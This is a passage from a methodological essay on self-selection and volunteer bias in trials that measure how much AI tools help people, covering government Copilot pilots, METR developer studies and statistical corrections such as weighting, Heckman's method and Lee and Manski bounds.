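In *The Volunteer Subject* (1975), the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow reviewed research on who takes part in behavioural studies. They were most confident that volunteers tend to be better educated, more intelligent, more sociable, of higher social class and more eager for approval than non-volunteers. They also concluded that people volunteer more readily when the topic interests them, which suggests that AI trials attract people who are interested in AI.

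Comparing volunteers with non-volunteers is difficult because non-volunteers usually provide no data. Slonim, Wang and colleagues (*Opting-in*, 2013) avoided this problem by collecting data on a whole group of potential recruits before inviting them to an economics laboratory experiment. Those who came had lower incomes, worked fewer hours and did more voluntary work than those who stayed away. Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (*Is there selection bias in laboratory experiments?*, 2013) used a similar design to study trust and attitudes to risk among 1,173 students. On the whole, students who later came to the laboratory did not differ significantly from the rest, although those who had shown less trust in a classroom game were more likely to come. Volunteers can therefore have unusual incomes or working hours and still be fairly typical in the trait a study measures.

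The best-known measurements of volunteer bias come from UK Biobank, a health database of about 500,000 people. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) reported that only 5.5% of the 9.2 million people invited had joined. At ages 70 to 74, death rates were 46% lower among male participants and 56% lower among female participants than among men and women, respectively, in the general population.

Volunteering can also distort the relationships between characteristics. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (2024) compared 21 such relationships in UK Biobank with census data and found substantial bias in all of them. Weighting removed 87% of the bias on average. Some relationships had the wrong sign. For example, older participants reported better health than younger ones, but the census showed the opposite.

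Older volunteers can be healthier than younger volunteers, even when older people in general are less healthy, if poor health discourages older people from joining more than it discourages younger people. Suppose 80% of younger people and 60% of older people are healthy. If 2% of older people in poor health join, and 10% of everyone else does, then 80% of the younger volunteers are healthy, compared with 88% of the older ones.

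UK Biobank gives more reliable results for some other questions. Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) compared it with 18 nationally representative studies and found that risk factors such as smoking had broadly similar links with death in both.

None of these relationships is a treatment effect from a randomized trial, where random assignment would prevent a false link of this kind.

### AI use, interest and skill among volunteers

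There is little direct evidence on whether study volunteers use AI more than other people, and some of it is old. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to summarize scientific abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. In a Pew Research Center survey from March 2023, 14% of US adults had ever tried ChatGPT. Crowdworkers probably used AI much more than the public at that time, but the study was small, and AI use has since become so common that the gap may be quite different now.

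The UK's Department for Work and Pensions made a more recent comparison in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It surveyed 1,716 staff with licences for Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and 2,535 staff without them, chosen to match the first group on grade and business area. The evaluators measured how strongly each characteristic was associated with having a licence, from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible).

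| Characteristic | Association with having a licence |
|---|---|
| Initial interest in Copilot | 0.48 |
| Previous experience with AI | 0.34 |
| Job role | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.14 |
| Grade | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.04 |

The two groups were fairly similar in age, grade and gender, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed the differences most likely to matter in a study of AI.

Evidence on people who do not answer AI surveys is mostly indirect. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial of 20,000 licences across 12 UK public bodies and a survey that drew 7,115 responses. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but usage data suggest that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These measures differ, since some people may have tried Copilot and then stopped. Even so, people who used it little were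 probably less likely to respond.

Respondents reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If the 20% of licence holders who were inactive saved nothing, and everyone else saved as much as the respondents who used Copilot, the average for all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. It would be lower if active users who didn't answer the survey saved less than those who did.

The largest gap in the evidence is about skill at using AI. There is good reason to think that volunteers are often keener on AI, but much less evidence that they are better at using it. None of the uplift trials described so far gave the same test of AI skill to its volunteers and to a random sample of its target population. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues named differences in people's ability to use AI, and changes in that ability over time, as threats to the validity of their own studies.

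### Voluntary trials at work

The Department for Work and Pensions gave out its 3,549 licences on a first-come, first-served basis, often on the recommendation of managers or colleagues. Only office staff could get one, so the trial excluded job centre staff who work directly with the public. Participants reported their own outcomes, which nobody had measured before the trial.

The evaluators compared users with non-users and then adjusted for more and more differences between them. Satisfaction with the job and with the quality of work was measured on a seven-point scale.

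| Adjusted for | Time saved per day | Gain in job satisfaction | Gain in satisfaction with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 minutes | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Business area, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 minutes | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| All of these plus interest in AI | 19 minutes | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| All of these plus experience with AI | 19 minutes | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Adjusting for interest in AI therefore raised the estimate of how much time Copilot saves but lowered the estimate of how much it improves job satisfaction. The Department for Work and Pensions suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on tasks such as searching for information or refining emails even without Copilot. Comparing them with less enthusiastic colleagues would understate the time Copilot saves. But the evaluators also warn that self-selection may have exaggerated Copilot's benefits, because enthusiasts may be more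 inclined to report good experiences. Both biases could be present, and their net effect is unknown.

The adjustment may also have gone too far. Staff reported their initial interest in Copilot after months of using it, and the evaluators acknowledge that this experience may have affected their answers. Suppose keen staff spend 60 minutes a day on a task without Copilot, other staff spend 40, and Copilot saves everyone 10. If 80% of users and 30% of non-users are keen, both groups average 46 minutes, so without adjustment Copilot appears to save no time. Adjusting for true initial interest gives the correct saving of 10 minutes. But if all the users say they were keen from the start, the adjustment compares their 46 minutes with the 60 minutes of keen non-users, and the estimated saving is 14.

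The 19 minutes is also doubtful because it appears to be an average per task. The department's separate estimates for eight tasks average 19 minutes and add up to 155 minutes a day. Most people may not do all eight tasks every day, but only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour in total. Some of the estimated saving may therefore come from remaining differences between the groups, or from differences in how they answered the survey.

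Even a perfect adjustment of this kind would not show how much time Copilot would save reluctant staff. It would remove the effect of enthusiasm on how long staff take without Copilot, but the model estimates a single saving for everyone. If keen staff save more time than reluctant staff, that estimate depends on who got licences.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, describes a pilot in which the department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. It then asked licence holders to keep a diary of their Copilot use for a week. Volunteers returned 82% of the 300 usable diaries, so roughly 35% of volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with 18% of the randomly selected staff.

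Volunteers and randomly selected people did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with Copilot. This is weak evidence that volunteering matters less than one might expect, because only about 54 randomly selected people returned diaries, and they had chosen to do so. With groups of 246 and 54, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The department also compared how likely the two groups were to recommend Copilot, how much training they had done and how many tasks they recorded. It did not compare how much time they saved, and satisfaction may be a poor substitute for that. Diarists reported small time savings on most tasks, yet the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that these had raised productivity.

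HMRC, the UK tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants saved about 60 minutes a week, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey. That is less than half of the 130 minutes a week implied by the Government Digital Service's cross-government figure of 26 minutes a day. The gap is consistent with volunteers and keen survey respondents reporting larger savings, but it does not measure self-selection bias, because the Government Digital Service made no similar adjustments and the staff and their work also differed.

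In an Australian government trial of Copilot, participants nominated themselves, which the country's Digital Transformation Agency said contributed to "a degree of selection bias". Selection can also continue after people receive licences. In the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial*, organizations assigned about 1,900 licences, staff redeemed about 1,270 of them, and the main analysis used 424 survey responses. Programmers who did not activate the tool, or who lost interest in it, probably had less influence on the results than those who liked it.

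These workplace trials let people use a tool as much or as little as they liked. Such an offer attracts enthusiasts, so if enthusiasts save more time than others, the results probably overstate the time saved across the whole workforce. METR's trials probably erred in the opposite direction, because developers had to do some of their work without AI and some of those keenest on AI refused.

Suppose a workforce has equal numbers of enthusiasts, who would save 30 minutes a day with AI, moderates, who would save 15, and sceptics, who would save nothing. The true average saving is 15 minutes. If a trial offers free licences and the sceptics stay away, the average among its participants will be 22.5 minutes. If a trial requires people to spend half their time without AI and the enthusiasts stay away, the average will be 7.5. Even with perfect random assignment in both trials, the results would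 differ threefold, solely because the trials' terms attracted different volunteers.

### The CORE-Bench uplift study

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The five coauthors who took part in the uplift study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* all had a master's degree in data science and experience with this kind of reproduction. They also chose the 20 papers, but none of them worked on a paper they had seen while choosing.

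Half of the 50 attempts to reproduce a result used an AI agent. Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long. This probably understates the difference, because five of those 25 attempts reached the three-hour time limit and none of the attempts with the agent did.

The agent completed 19 of its 25 attempts without any real help, so the participants' skill with AI probably mattered little in those cases. Their skill at doing the work themselves mattered more. If the agent takes an hour no matter who starts it, someone who would take two hours alone saves half their time, and someone who would take four saves three-quarters. A less experienced researcher might therefore have gained more than these five did, and a specialist might have gained less.

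The published logs cannot rule out demand effects, because they show what each coauthor did but not how fast that person could have worked.

### Do convenience samples give similar effects?

Most AI trials use convenience samples, meaning people who are easy to recruit. Political scientists have tested whether such samples give the same treatment effects as representative ones. In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) ran 20 experiments both on Mechanical Turk and with a representative sample of the US population. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly vary the wording or information people see and compare their answers. Many of the effects were similar in the two samples.

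In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) investigated why effects match across samples. They compared 27 experiments with repeats on other samples, using 101,745 survey responses in total. They found that effects match mostly because they are about the same for everyone, rather than because they vary in ways unrelated to who takes part. In the earlier formula for self-selection bias, this means that s, the spread of the effect across people, is small, so the bias is small however unusual the volunteers are.

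Studies of other treatments have found large differences. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) analysed 111 randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households, of a scheme that sent US households reports on their energy use. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, but the predictions were much too high. Energy companies in more environmentalist areas had been more likely to adopt the scheme, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies had also started with customers who used a lot of energy. Because companies made these selections, recruiting more households at the first ten sites would not have corrected the error.

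In *Behaviour within a Clinical Trial and Implications for Mammography Guidelines*, Kowalski (2023) found that effects can also vary with people's choices inside a single trial. The data came from a Canadian trial of breast cancer screening, in which some women had mammograms whether or not the trial offered them. Kowalski studied one of the main harms of screening, overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The women most likely to have mammograms were healthier and of higher social status than the others, but their level of overdiagnosis was at least 3.5 times as high. This suggests that people who choose a treatment do not always benefit from it more than others would.

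### Which cases do AI studies resemble?

Survey experiments are a poor guide to most AI trials. Everyone in a survey experiment reads much the same short text, which takes little skill. Participants with AI access must decide when to use it, what to ask and whether to trust the answer, so the same tool can help one person a great deal and waste another's time. Survey experiments are a better guide to AI studies that leave participants little to decide, such as one in which everyone reads the same AI-written advice.

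Some evidence suggests that the effect of AI varies with users' familiarity with it. In the cross-government Copilot trial, professions and departments whose staff were less familiar and less confident with AI reported smaller time savings. However, the savings were self-reported, and these groups also did different work. Policy staff, for example, said that Copilot handled nuance and conflicting opinions poorly, which would be a problem even for an expert user.

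Skill at the job itself can have the opposite effect. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled gained only a little speed and did slightly worse work. The assistant was much weaker than current models, so the size of these effects may not apply today, but the study shows that AI can affect people in the same job very differently.

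Volunteers may be better than average both at using AI and at their jobs. If AI skill increases the gain from AI and job skill reduces it, the two differences bias the estimate in opposite directions, and volunteers' greater ability alone is not enough to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose AI saves typical workers 20% of their time. If volunteers' AI skill adds 10 percentage points and their job skill subtracts 8, a trial would find a saving of 22%. In another occupation with the same typical saving, the figures might be 3 and 12, and the trial would find 11%.

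As AI agents do more of the work by themselves, skill with AI may matter less. This would make the results of AI trials easier to generalize, but the effect would still vary from person to person, because people differ in how well they do the work without AI.

Allcott's results apply more closely to workplace trials. An employer that agrees to test an AI tool probably expects to benefit, and may start with the teams whose work best suits the tool. If so, early trials would overstate what later adopters can expect, even if every employee on those teams took part. Nobody has yet tested this for AI with nearly as many trials as Allcott's 111.

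Researchers can check whether an effect varies among the people in their trial, as Coppock and colleagues did, but this takes a large sample. If they split participants into two equal groups, such as keen and less keen users, the estimated difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the estimated overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many participants. If the 110 participants in the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed were just enough to detect the overall effect, the check would need 440, and it still wouldn't measure the effect on people too reluctant to join.

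## Correcting for selection after the study

When reluctant people stay out of a trial, researchers can try to correct its result afterwards. No method recovers the missing data, so every correction relies on an assumption about the people who stayed out. Weaker assumptions leave a wider range of possible answers. Researchers who assume that volunteers gain as much from AI as similar non-volunteers can report a single corrected number. If they assume nothing about the non-volunteers, the range may run from a large harm to a large benefit.

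### Weighting participants by their chance of taking part

Weighting counts some participants more than others so that the sample resembles the target population. If people of a certain kind had a one in ten chance of taking part, each participant of that kind stands for ten people. Let π(x) be the chance that someone with recorded characteristics x takes part. Each participant's weight is

w = 1 / π(x)

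and, with Y as the outcome, the estimated effect is

Σ(wY) / Σw for participants with AI − Σ(wY) / Σw for participants without AI

Cole and Stuart used weights like these in 2010 to extend a trial's result to a target population. In *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights* (2018), Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues worked out the method's statistical properties. The method requires data on the same characteristics for the participants and for a random sample of the target population, but it requires outcomes only for the participants. Researchers usually estimate π(x) by logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no variables.

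Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers, and those who use AI most are the least willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it.

| Programmers | Number | Took part | Weight | Minutes AI saves per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 400 | 40 (10%) | 10 | 30 |
| Light AI users | 600 | 180 (30%) | 3.33 | 10 |

The 220 participants save an average of 13.6 minutes. Weighting counts the 40 heavy users as 400 people and the 180 light users as 600, which raises the estimate to 18 minutes, the true average for the company. To estimate the effect for only the 780 programmers who stayed out, researchers would instead use the weight (1 − π(x)) / π(x), following a formula in *Data integration in causal inference*. The estimate is then 19.2 minutes.

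Weighting works only if participants gain as much from AI as non-participants with the same recorded characteristics, so nothing unrecorded can influence both whether people take part and how much they gain. Every kind of person in the target population must also have some chance of taking part.

Unrecorded differences are hard to rule out. Suppose half of the heavy users run several AI agents at once and would save 45 minutes, the other half would save 15, and nobody recorded which users run several agents. If 10 of the 200 agent users join and 30 of the other 200, the heavy users in the trial save only 22.5 minutes on average. The unweighted estimate is then 12.3 minutes and the weighted one 15, so weighting removes about half of the error. In simulations by Buchanan and colleagues, weighting likewise removed the bias when the model included both relevant characteristics, but only about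 half of it when they left one out.

Weighting can make an estimate worse if it corrects only one of two differences that had been cancelling out. In an earlier example, AI saved typical workers 20% of their time, but a trial found 22% because volunteers' AI skill added 10 percentage points and their job skill subtracted 8. A researcher who weighted for job skill alone would report 30%. Workplace trials risk this error because personnel records cover age, grade and job but probably not interest in AI or skill at using it. In the Department for Work and Pensions' Copilot trial, licence holders differed from other staff most in interest and experience.

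Attackers do not meet the requirement that everyone has some chance of joining. Suppose a target population contains 990 ordinary novices, a tenth of whom join, and 10 attackers, none of whom join. The 99 participants each get a weight of 10 and together stand for the 990 novices, so the attackers are still missing. If the target population is attackers alone, their chance of joining is zero and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. Researchers could weight students to match the age and education of known attackers, but they would be assuming that a student gains as much from AI as an attacker of the same age and education.

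Developers who would never agree to work without AI are likewise missing from a trial that requires them to do so. The software gives no warning of this, because logistic regression always estimates a greater than zero chance of joining, even for people who never would.

Weighting suits red-team competitions better, as long as both experts and novices enter. In the earlier example, experts were half of the competitors but 5% of attackers. Weighting each expert by 0.1 and each novice by 1.9 corrects the success rate against model A from 15.5% to 2.45%. But the organizers would need to know what share of attackers are experts, and there is no census of attackers.

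Large weights also reduce precision, because they give a few people a large influence on the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 167 for the 220 programmers. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* found that volunteering reduced UK Biobank's effective sample size to 32% of the original. That still leaves a large sample in a database of half a million people, but the same loss would leave a trial of 110 people, the median size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, with the precision of about 35.

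Some researchers limit the largest weights. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control*, which extends a trial among older adults to ordinary patients, truncated any estimated probability of taking part that was below 1%. This stops a few unusual volunteers from dominating the result, but it also gives too little weight to the kinds of people who were least likely to join, which brings back some of the bias.

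### Modelling the decision to take part

Heckman's two-step correction, published in 1979, tries to deal with the unrecorded differences that weighting misses. In the first step, researchers use data on everyone they invited to estimate how likely each person was to join. Someone who joined despite having a low estimated chance was probably unusually willing for reasons that nobody recorded. In the second step, researchers add a term for this hidden willingness to their model of the outcome. For a randomized trial that a share p of those invited join, the result is

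V = P + kλ(p)

As before, V is the average effect among volunteers and P is the average effect in the target population. The number k measures how strongly hidden willingness is related to the effect of AI. If willingness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the inverse Mills ratio λ(p) is the average hidden willingness of those who join, in standard deviations. It is 1.52 when 16% of people join, 0.80 when half do, and 0 when everyone does.

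Suppose a company randomly divides its programmers into two groups, invites both to a trial, and sends one group many more reminders. Without the reminders, 16% join and AI saves them 8% of their time. With the reminders, 50% join and AI saves them 12%. This gives two equations:

8 = P + 1.52k

12 = P + 0.80k

Solving gives k ≈ −5.5 and P = 16.4%. The least willing programmers seem to gain the most, so the corrected estimate is higher than either trial result.

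The correction works here because reminders change who joins without changing how much AI helps them. Without such a variable, researchers must rely on characteristics like AI experience, which affect both joining and the outcome. They then can't tell whether experienced people did better because of their experience or their hidden willingness to join. The calculation still produces an answer, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that willingness follows a bell curve.

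Variables that affect who joins a study but not how they perform in it are hard to find unless researchers create them. Randomly assigned reminders and randomly varied pay are strong candidates, although pay may also change how hard people work. Distance from the laboratory probably affected who joined Active Site's trial, which required attendance at 39 sessions, but people who live near Boston's universities may also know more biology. A deadline at work would keep programmers out of a trial, but it would also change the tasks they had to do.

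Even a good variable provides no data on people who refuse to join no matter what the researchers try. In the example, the programmers who joined only because of the reminders saved an average of 13.9%. The other half of the company never joined, so the estimate depends on what researchers assume about them.

| Assumption about those who never join | Their saving | Saving for the whole company |
|---|---|---|
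| They gain as much as those who needed reminders | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Willingness follows a bell curve, as in Heckman's method | 20.8% | 16.4% |
| From the most to the least willing, the saving rises in a straight line | 23.8% | 17.9% |

All three assumptions fit the two trial results perfectly, so the data cannot show which is right. The correction also magnifies chance errors. If each trial result has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the corrected estimate of 16.4% has a standard error of about 7 points.

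### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that assumes nothing about the people who stayed out and reports every answer that remains possible. It is simplest when the outcome is success or failure. At one extreme, AI turns every non-participant's failure into a success, and at the other it turns every success into a failure. The average effect among non-participants, N, therefore lies between −1 and 1. Since P = pV + (1 − p)N, the effect in the whole population must lie between

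pV − (1 − p) and pV + (1 − p)

Suppose AI raises volunteers' chance of success by 10 percentage points (0.10). If 30% of people take part, the effect in the population could be anything from −0.67 to 0.73. If 90% take part, the range is −0.01 to 0.19, which still does not quite establish that AI helps on average. If p is the share of people who take part and V is the effect among volunteers, the range is 2(1 − p) wide whatever the value of V. When V is positive, the range excludes zero only if p is greater than 1 / (1 + V), which means participation above about 91% for an effect of 0.10 and 67% for an effect of 0.50.

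These limits assume V is known exactly. If the confidence interval for V runs from 0 to 0.20, the range at 90% participation widens to −0.10 to 0.28.

The method needs only V and p, but researchers who recruit through public advertisements do not know what share of people would join if invited. Even when they know the share, it may be very small. A trial with a 2% participation rate, like that of METR's survey, would leave a range from −0.98 to 0.98.

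Completion times cause another difficulty. AI can save at most 100% of the time a task takes, but it can add any amount, so the range has no lower end unless researchers choose one.

Researchers can narrow the range if they know how often non-participants succeed without AI. If that rate is b, AI can lower their success rate by at most b and raise it by at most 1 − b. Suppose 30% of people volunteer, AI raises their success rate by 10 percentage points, and non-volunteers succeed 2% of the time without AI. The average effect across the population is then between 1.6 and 71.6 percentage points. Because this whole range is above zero, researchers can conclude that AI helps on average, which they could not conclude from the basic bounds.

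This refinement suits misuse studies because many dangerous tasks have low success rates without AI, but it mostly tightens the lower limit. Safety decisions depend on the upper limit, which is the most that AI could increase attackers' success, and it has hardly moved from 73 points. When the target population is attackers, none of whom took part in the trial, p is zero and the trial result drops out of the formula.

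### Trimming bounds for unequal dropout

Lee's bounds (2009) apply when people drop out after researchers have assigned them to a group. They give a much narrower range than worst-case bounds but require an assumption about why people leave. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) traces the idea to earlier work by Horowitz and Manski.

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and 90 finish with AI and 75 without it. Lee assumes monotonicity, meaning that anyone who would finish without AI would also finish with it. Because the groups were formed at random, about 75 of the 90 finishers in the AI group would have finished either way. The other 15, a sixth of the 90, stayed only because they had AI. A fair comparison would leave those 15 out, but nobody knows who they are.

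Researchers therefore calculate the two extremes. They remove the best-scoring sixth of the AI group's finishers to get the lowest possible effect, and then the worst-scoring sixth to get the highest. If f₁ and f₀ are the shares who finish with and without AI, the share to remove is

(f₁ − f₀) / f₁ = (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.90 = 1/6

Suppose 15 of the AI group's finishers score 40 points, 60 score 60 points and 15 score 80 points, while the control group's finishers average 55. Without trimming, AI appears to add 5 points. Removing the top 15 lowers the AI group's average from 60 to 56, and removing the bottom 15 raises it to 64, so the effect is between 1 and 9 points.

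For a success-or-failure outcome, *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes finding the limits by assuming that the unknown results were all successes or all failures. If 54 of the 90 AI finishers succeed, removing 15 successes leaves 39 successes among 75 finishers (52%), and removing 15 failures leaves 54 among 75 (72%). If 48% of the control group's finishers succeed, AI raises the success rate by between 4 and 24 percentage points.

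The same calculation also works when developers abandon tasks, as they did in METR's second experiment. In the earlier example, AI saved 25% of the time on every task, but developers gave up on half of the long tasks when they couldn't use it, so AI appeared to save only 10%. They finished every task with AI and 75% without it, so researchers would remove a quarter of the tasks done with AI. Removing the longest gives an estimated saving of 25%, and removing the shortest gives an estimated slowdown of 5%. The true saving is at the top of this range because every abandoned task was long.

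*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that Lee's range applies only to people who would finish the study in either group. It does not cover people who would drop out if they lacked AI, or people who never joined.

Monotonicity fails if having AI keeps some people in the trial and drives others away. This happened in an earlier example, where AI appeared to add 12.5 points although it had no effect. Equal numbers left each group, so Lee's method would remove nobody and give 12.5 points as the exact effect.

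Active Site's cell-culture results for people with full attendance could have this problem. Full attendance was almost equally common in the two groups, so Lee's method would remove only about one control participant. The resulting range would be narrow, but reliable only if AI access affected everyone's attendance in the same direction.

Lee bounds require that treatment push everyone in the same direction, either towards staying in a study or towards leaving it. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* describes this as a strong requirement even among people with similar characteristics. It proposes a weaker version and notes that an extension by Semenova lets the direction differ between kinds of people. With that extension, the bounds could still hold if AI kept enthusiasts in a trial and drove sceptics away, provided that researchers had recorded each participant's attitude to AI.

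*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) applied Lee's method to an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Everyone could use Microsoft Copilot, but half had to follow a fixed procedure for writing a document with a partner. These pairs produced far fewer documents than pairs who worked as they liked. Each participant then did a second task alone, after training that differed between the groups. For one task, the trimming removed 23.7% of the results from the group with more documents, and for the other it removed 29.3%.

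Monotonicity is doubtful for the individual task, because trouble with the procedure may have discouraged some people from continuing, while the training may have encouraged others to finish. Farach and colleagues also analysed a separate outcome, whether each person produced a document. This outcome needs no correction for selection because it is known for everyone, but it does not show how good the missing documents would have been.

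### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers work out how different the non-participants would have to be to overturn a conclusion, and then judge whether so large a difference is plausible. If the conclusion would change once the population's average effect reached c, the effect among non-participants would have to be

N = (c − pV) / (1 − p)

The same trial can support one conclusion strongly and another weakly. In the earlier example, 30% of people join the trial, and AI raises their success rate by 10 points. To overturn the conclusion that AI helps on average, AI would have to lower non-participants' success rate by more than 4.3 points, which is impossible if they succeed only 2% of the time without it. But if a developer concludes that AI adds less than 15 points on average, a gain of 17.1 points among non-participants would overturn that conclusion, and such a gain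 is easy to imagine.

TFD's reanalysis of METR's data was an informal version of this, since it estimated how large the saving could be under generous assumptions about the missing work. The same approach can show what it would take for AI to save no time overall. If AI saved 6% of the time on half of all work, it would have to slow developers down by 6% on the other half. That seems unlikely for tasks that developers withheld because they wanted to use AI on them. But developers in METR's first trial also expected AI to help, and it slowed them down.

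When only a tiny share of the population takes part, the required N is almost equal to c, which merely restates the problem. Researchers can instead use the earlier bias formula to find how strongly joining would have to correlate with the effect to overturn the result. Suppose volunteers gain 10 points on average and the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points in the population. If 30% of people join, the true average effect would be zero at a correlation of 0.33. If 1% join, a correlation of 0.05 is enough, which researchers could hardly ever rule out.

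Sometimes researchers know that a characteristic affects how much AI helps but not how common it is in the target population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* covers this case. Suppose AI adds 20 points for people who are skilled at using it and 5 for everyone else. If 60% of a trial's participants are skilled, the average gain in the trial is 14 points. If researchers think that between 10% and 40% of the target population is skilled, the average gain in that population is between 6.5 and 11 points. It would be at least 10 points only if at least a third of the population were skilled.

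The main weakness of sensitivity analysis is that someone has to decide what is plausible. Researchers who choose the range after seeing the result can make almost any conclusion look robust. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks them to report every sensitivity analysis and to say which ones they planned in advance. Its list of things to vary includes the statistical model, the handling of missing data and participants' compliance, but not the effect among people who never joined the study.

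### The records that corrections need

These methods all require records of who was missing and at what stage. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover only some of these records.

| Record | Why it is needed | Do the 33 guidelines ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | To calculate the participation rate | Not by name |
| People screened and excluded | To separate the researchers' choices from participants' own | Yes, with counts and reasons for exclusions |
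| People who refused random assignment | To judge how far fear of losing AI affected who joined | Not by name |
| Tasks withheld | To estimate how much work is missing | No |
| Dropouts in each group | To calculate trimming bounds | Yes |

The guidelines also call for a flow diagram in the style of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials. A CONSORT diagram starts with the people assessed for eligibility, so it leaves out anyone who ignored the invitation. It includes people who declined to take part but does not separate those who objected to random assignment from those who were too busy, a distinction needed in AI trials.

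Another guideline is to record participants' AI use, skill and attitudes before random assignment. This would help with weighting only if someone also collected the same information from non-participants. The guidelines do include a question about how well the sample matches the target population, which may encourage researchers to collect that information. The guidelines are recent, and according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

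*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires less, because it mainly covers automated tests of AI models. When developers compare a model's score with people's, they must report how many people took the test and their qualifications. For full credit, they must also describe how they recruited these people and disclose likely sampling bias. For uplift studies, the standard gives only provisional advice in an appendix. Researchers should describe their recruitment and participants, and consider how a convenience sample may have affected the results. The advice on sampling does not include reporting how many people they approached or how many declined, though the appendix refers researchers to CONSORT.

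Published studies include some of the numbers needed for a correction. Anthropic reported how many people applied to its jailbreak programme, how many it invited and roughly how many were active. METR reported how many developers expressed interest in its first trial and how many tasks they dropped or failed to finish. It also reported the share of developers who withheld tasks from its second experiment, but a correction would need the share of tasks or working hours withheld.

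Farach and colleagues report that 37 people in the treatment group followed the procedure, 51 met their partners but did not use Copilot together, and 77 could not meet their partners. But the participants had signed up for an "AI Training Day", and the description of the sample does not include the number of employees the company invited.

Developers could easily record which tasks they withhold by listing every task they expect to do, predicting how much time AI would save on each, and marking the ones they refuse to submit. Suppose AI saves 12% of the time on tasks with large expected savings and 5% on the rest, as TFD estimated. If tasks with large expected savings make up 15% of the tasks submitted but 40% of the full list, and all tasks take equally long without AI, weighting the results to match the full list would raise the estimated saving from about 6% to 7.8%. The estimate would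 still be too low if many of the withheld tasks had far larger savings than any task submitted.

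## Random assignment and recruitment that leave less room for self-selection

Researchers have less bias to correct afterwards if fewer people and tasks are missing from the study. They can set the tasks in advance, make participants more willing to work without AI, or give AI to a randomly chosen part of an entire workforce. However, removing one of the choices participants make can make their other choices matter more.

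### Choosing tasks

When everyone does the same task, as in METR's fixed-task pilot, participants can't hold back the work they most want AI for. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to solve a workplace-style business problem with or without an AI assistant. They ran the experiment online and outside firms because hiring narrows the range of education among a firm's staff, and a trial in a firm full of graduates could not have compared more and less educated people. AI reduced the productivity gap between the two groups but did not close it.

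A fixed task may be unlike participants' own work. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best, so a task that is new to everyone may make AI look more useful than it is in an expert's daily work. In interviews with Paskov and colleagues, some practitioners proposed shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the work of developing realistic ones. Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers could then settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters.

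Researchers who want to study real work can draw tasks at random from an existing list, such as a team's issue tracker. If the tracker contains 100 open tasks, they might draw 20 and toss a coin for each to decide whether the developer may use AI. A developer can still refuse a task, but the researchers will know which one and can ask how long it would have taken. The list leaves out work that nobody records, including projects that people start only because AI makes them quick.

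Very long tasks are harder to include. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, assigning the condition by a fair coin flip adds an average of nine hours to the developer's work. Researchers could instead give such tasks a one in ten chance of going to the no-AI condition, which lowers the average to 1.8 extra hours. Weighting can correct for the uneven odds, but they would need about 2.8 times as many of these tasks for the same precision.

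### Refusing to work without AI

METR suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for half of their work over several months may accept a day without it. But a 20-hour task does not fit into a day, so short experiments may leave out the work that AI speeds up most.

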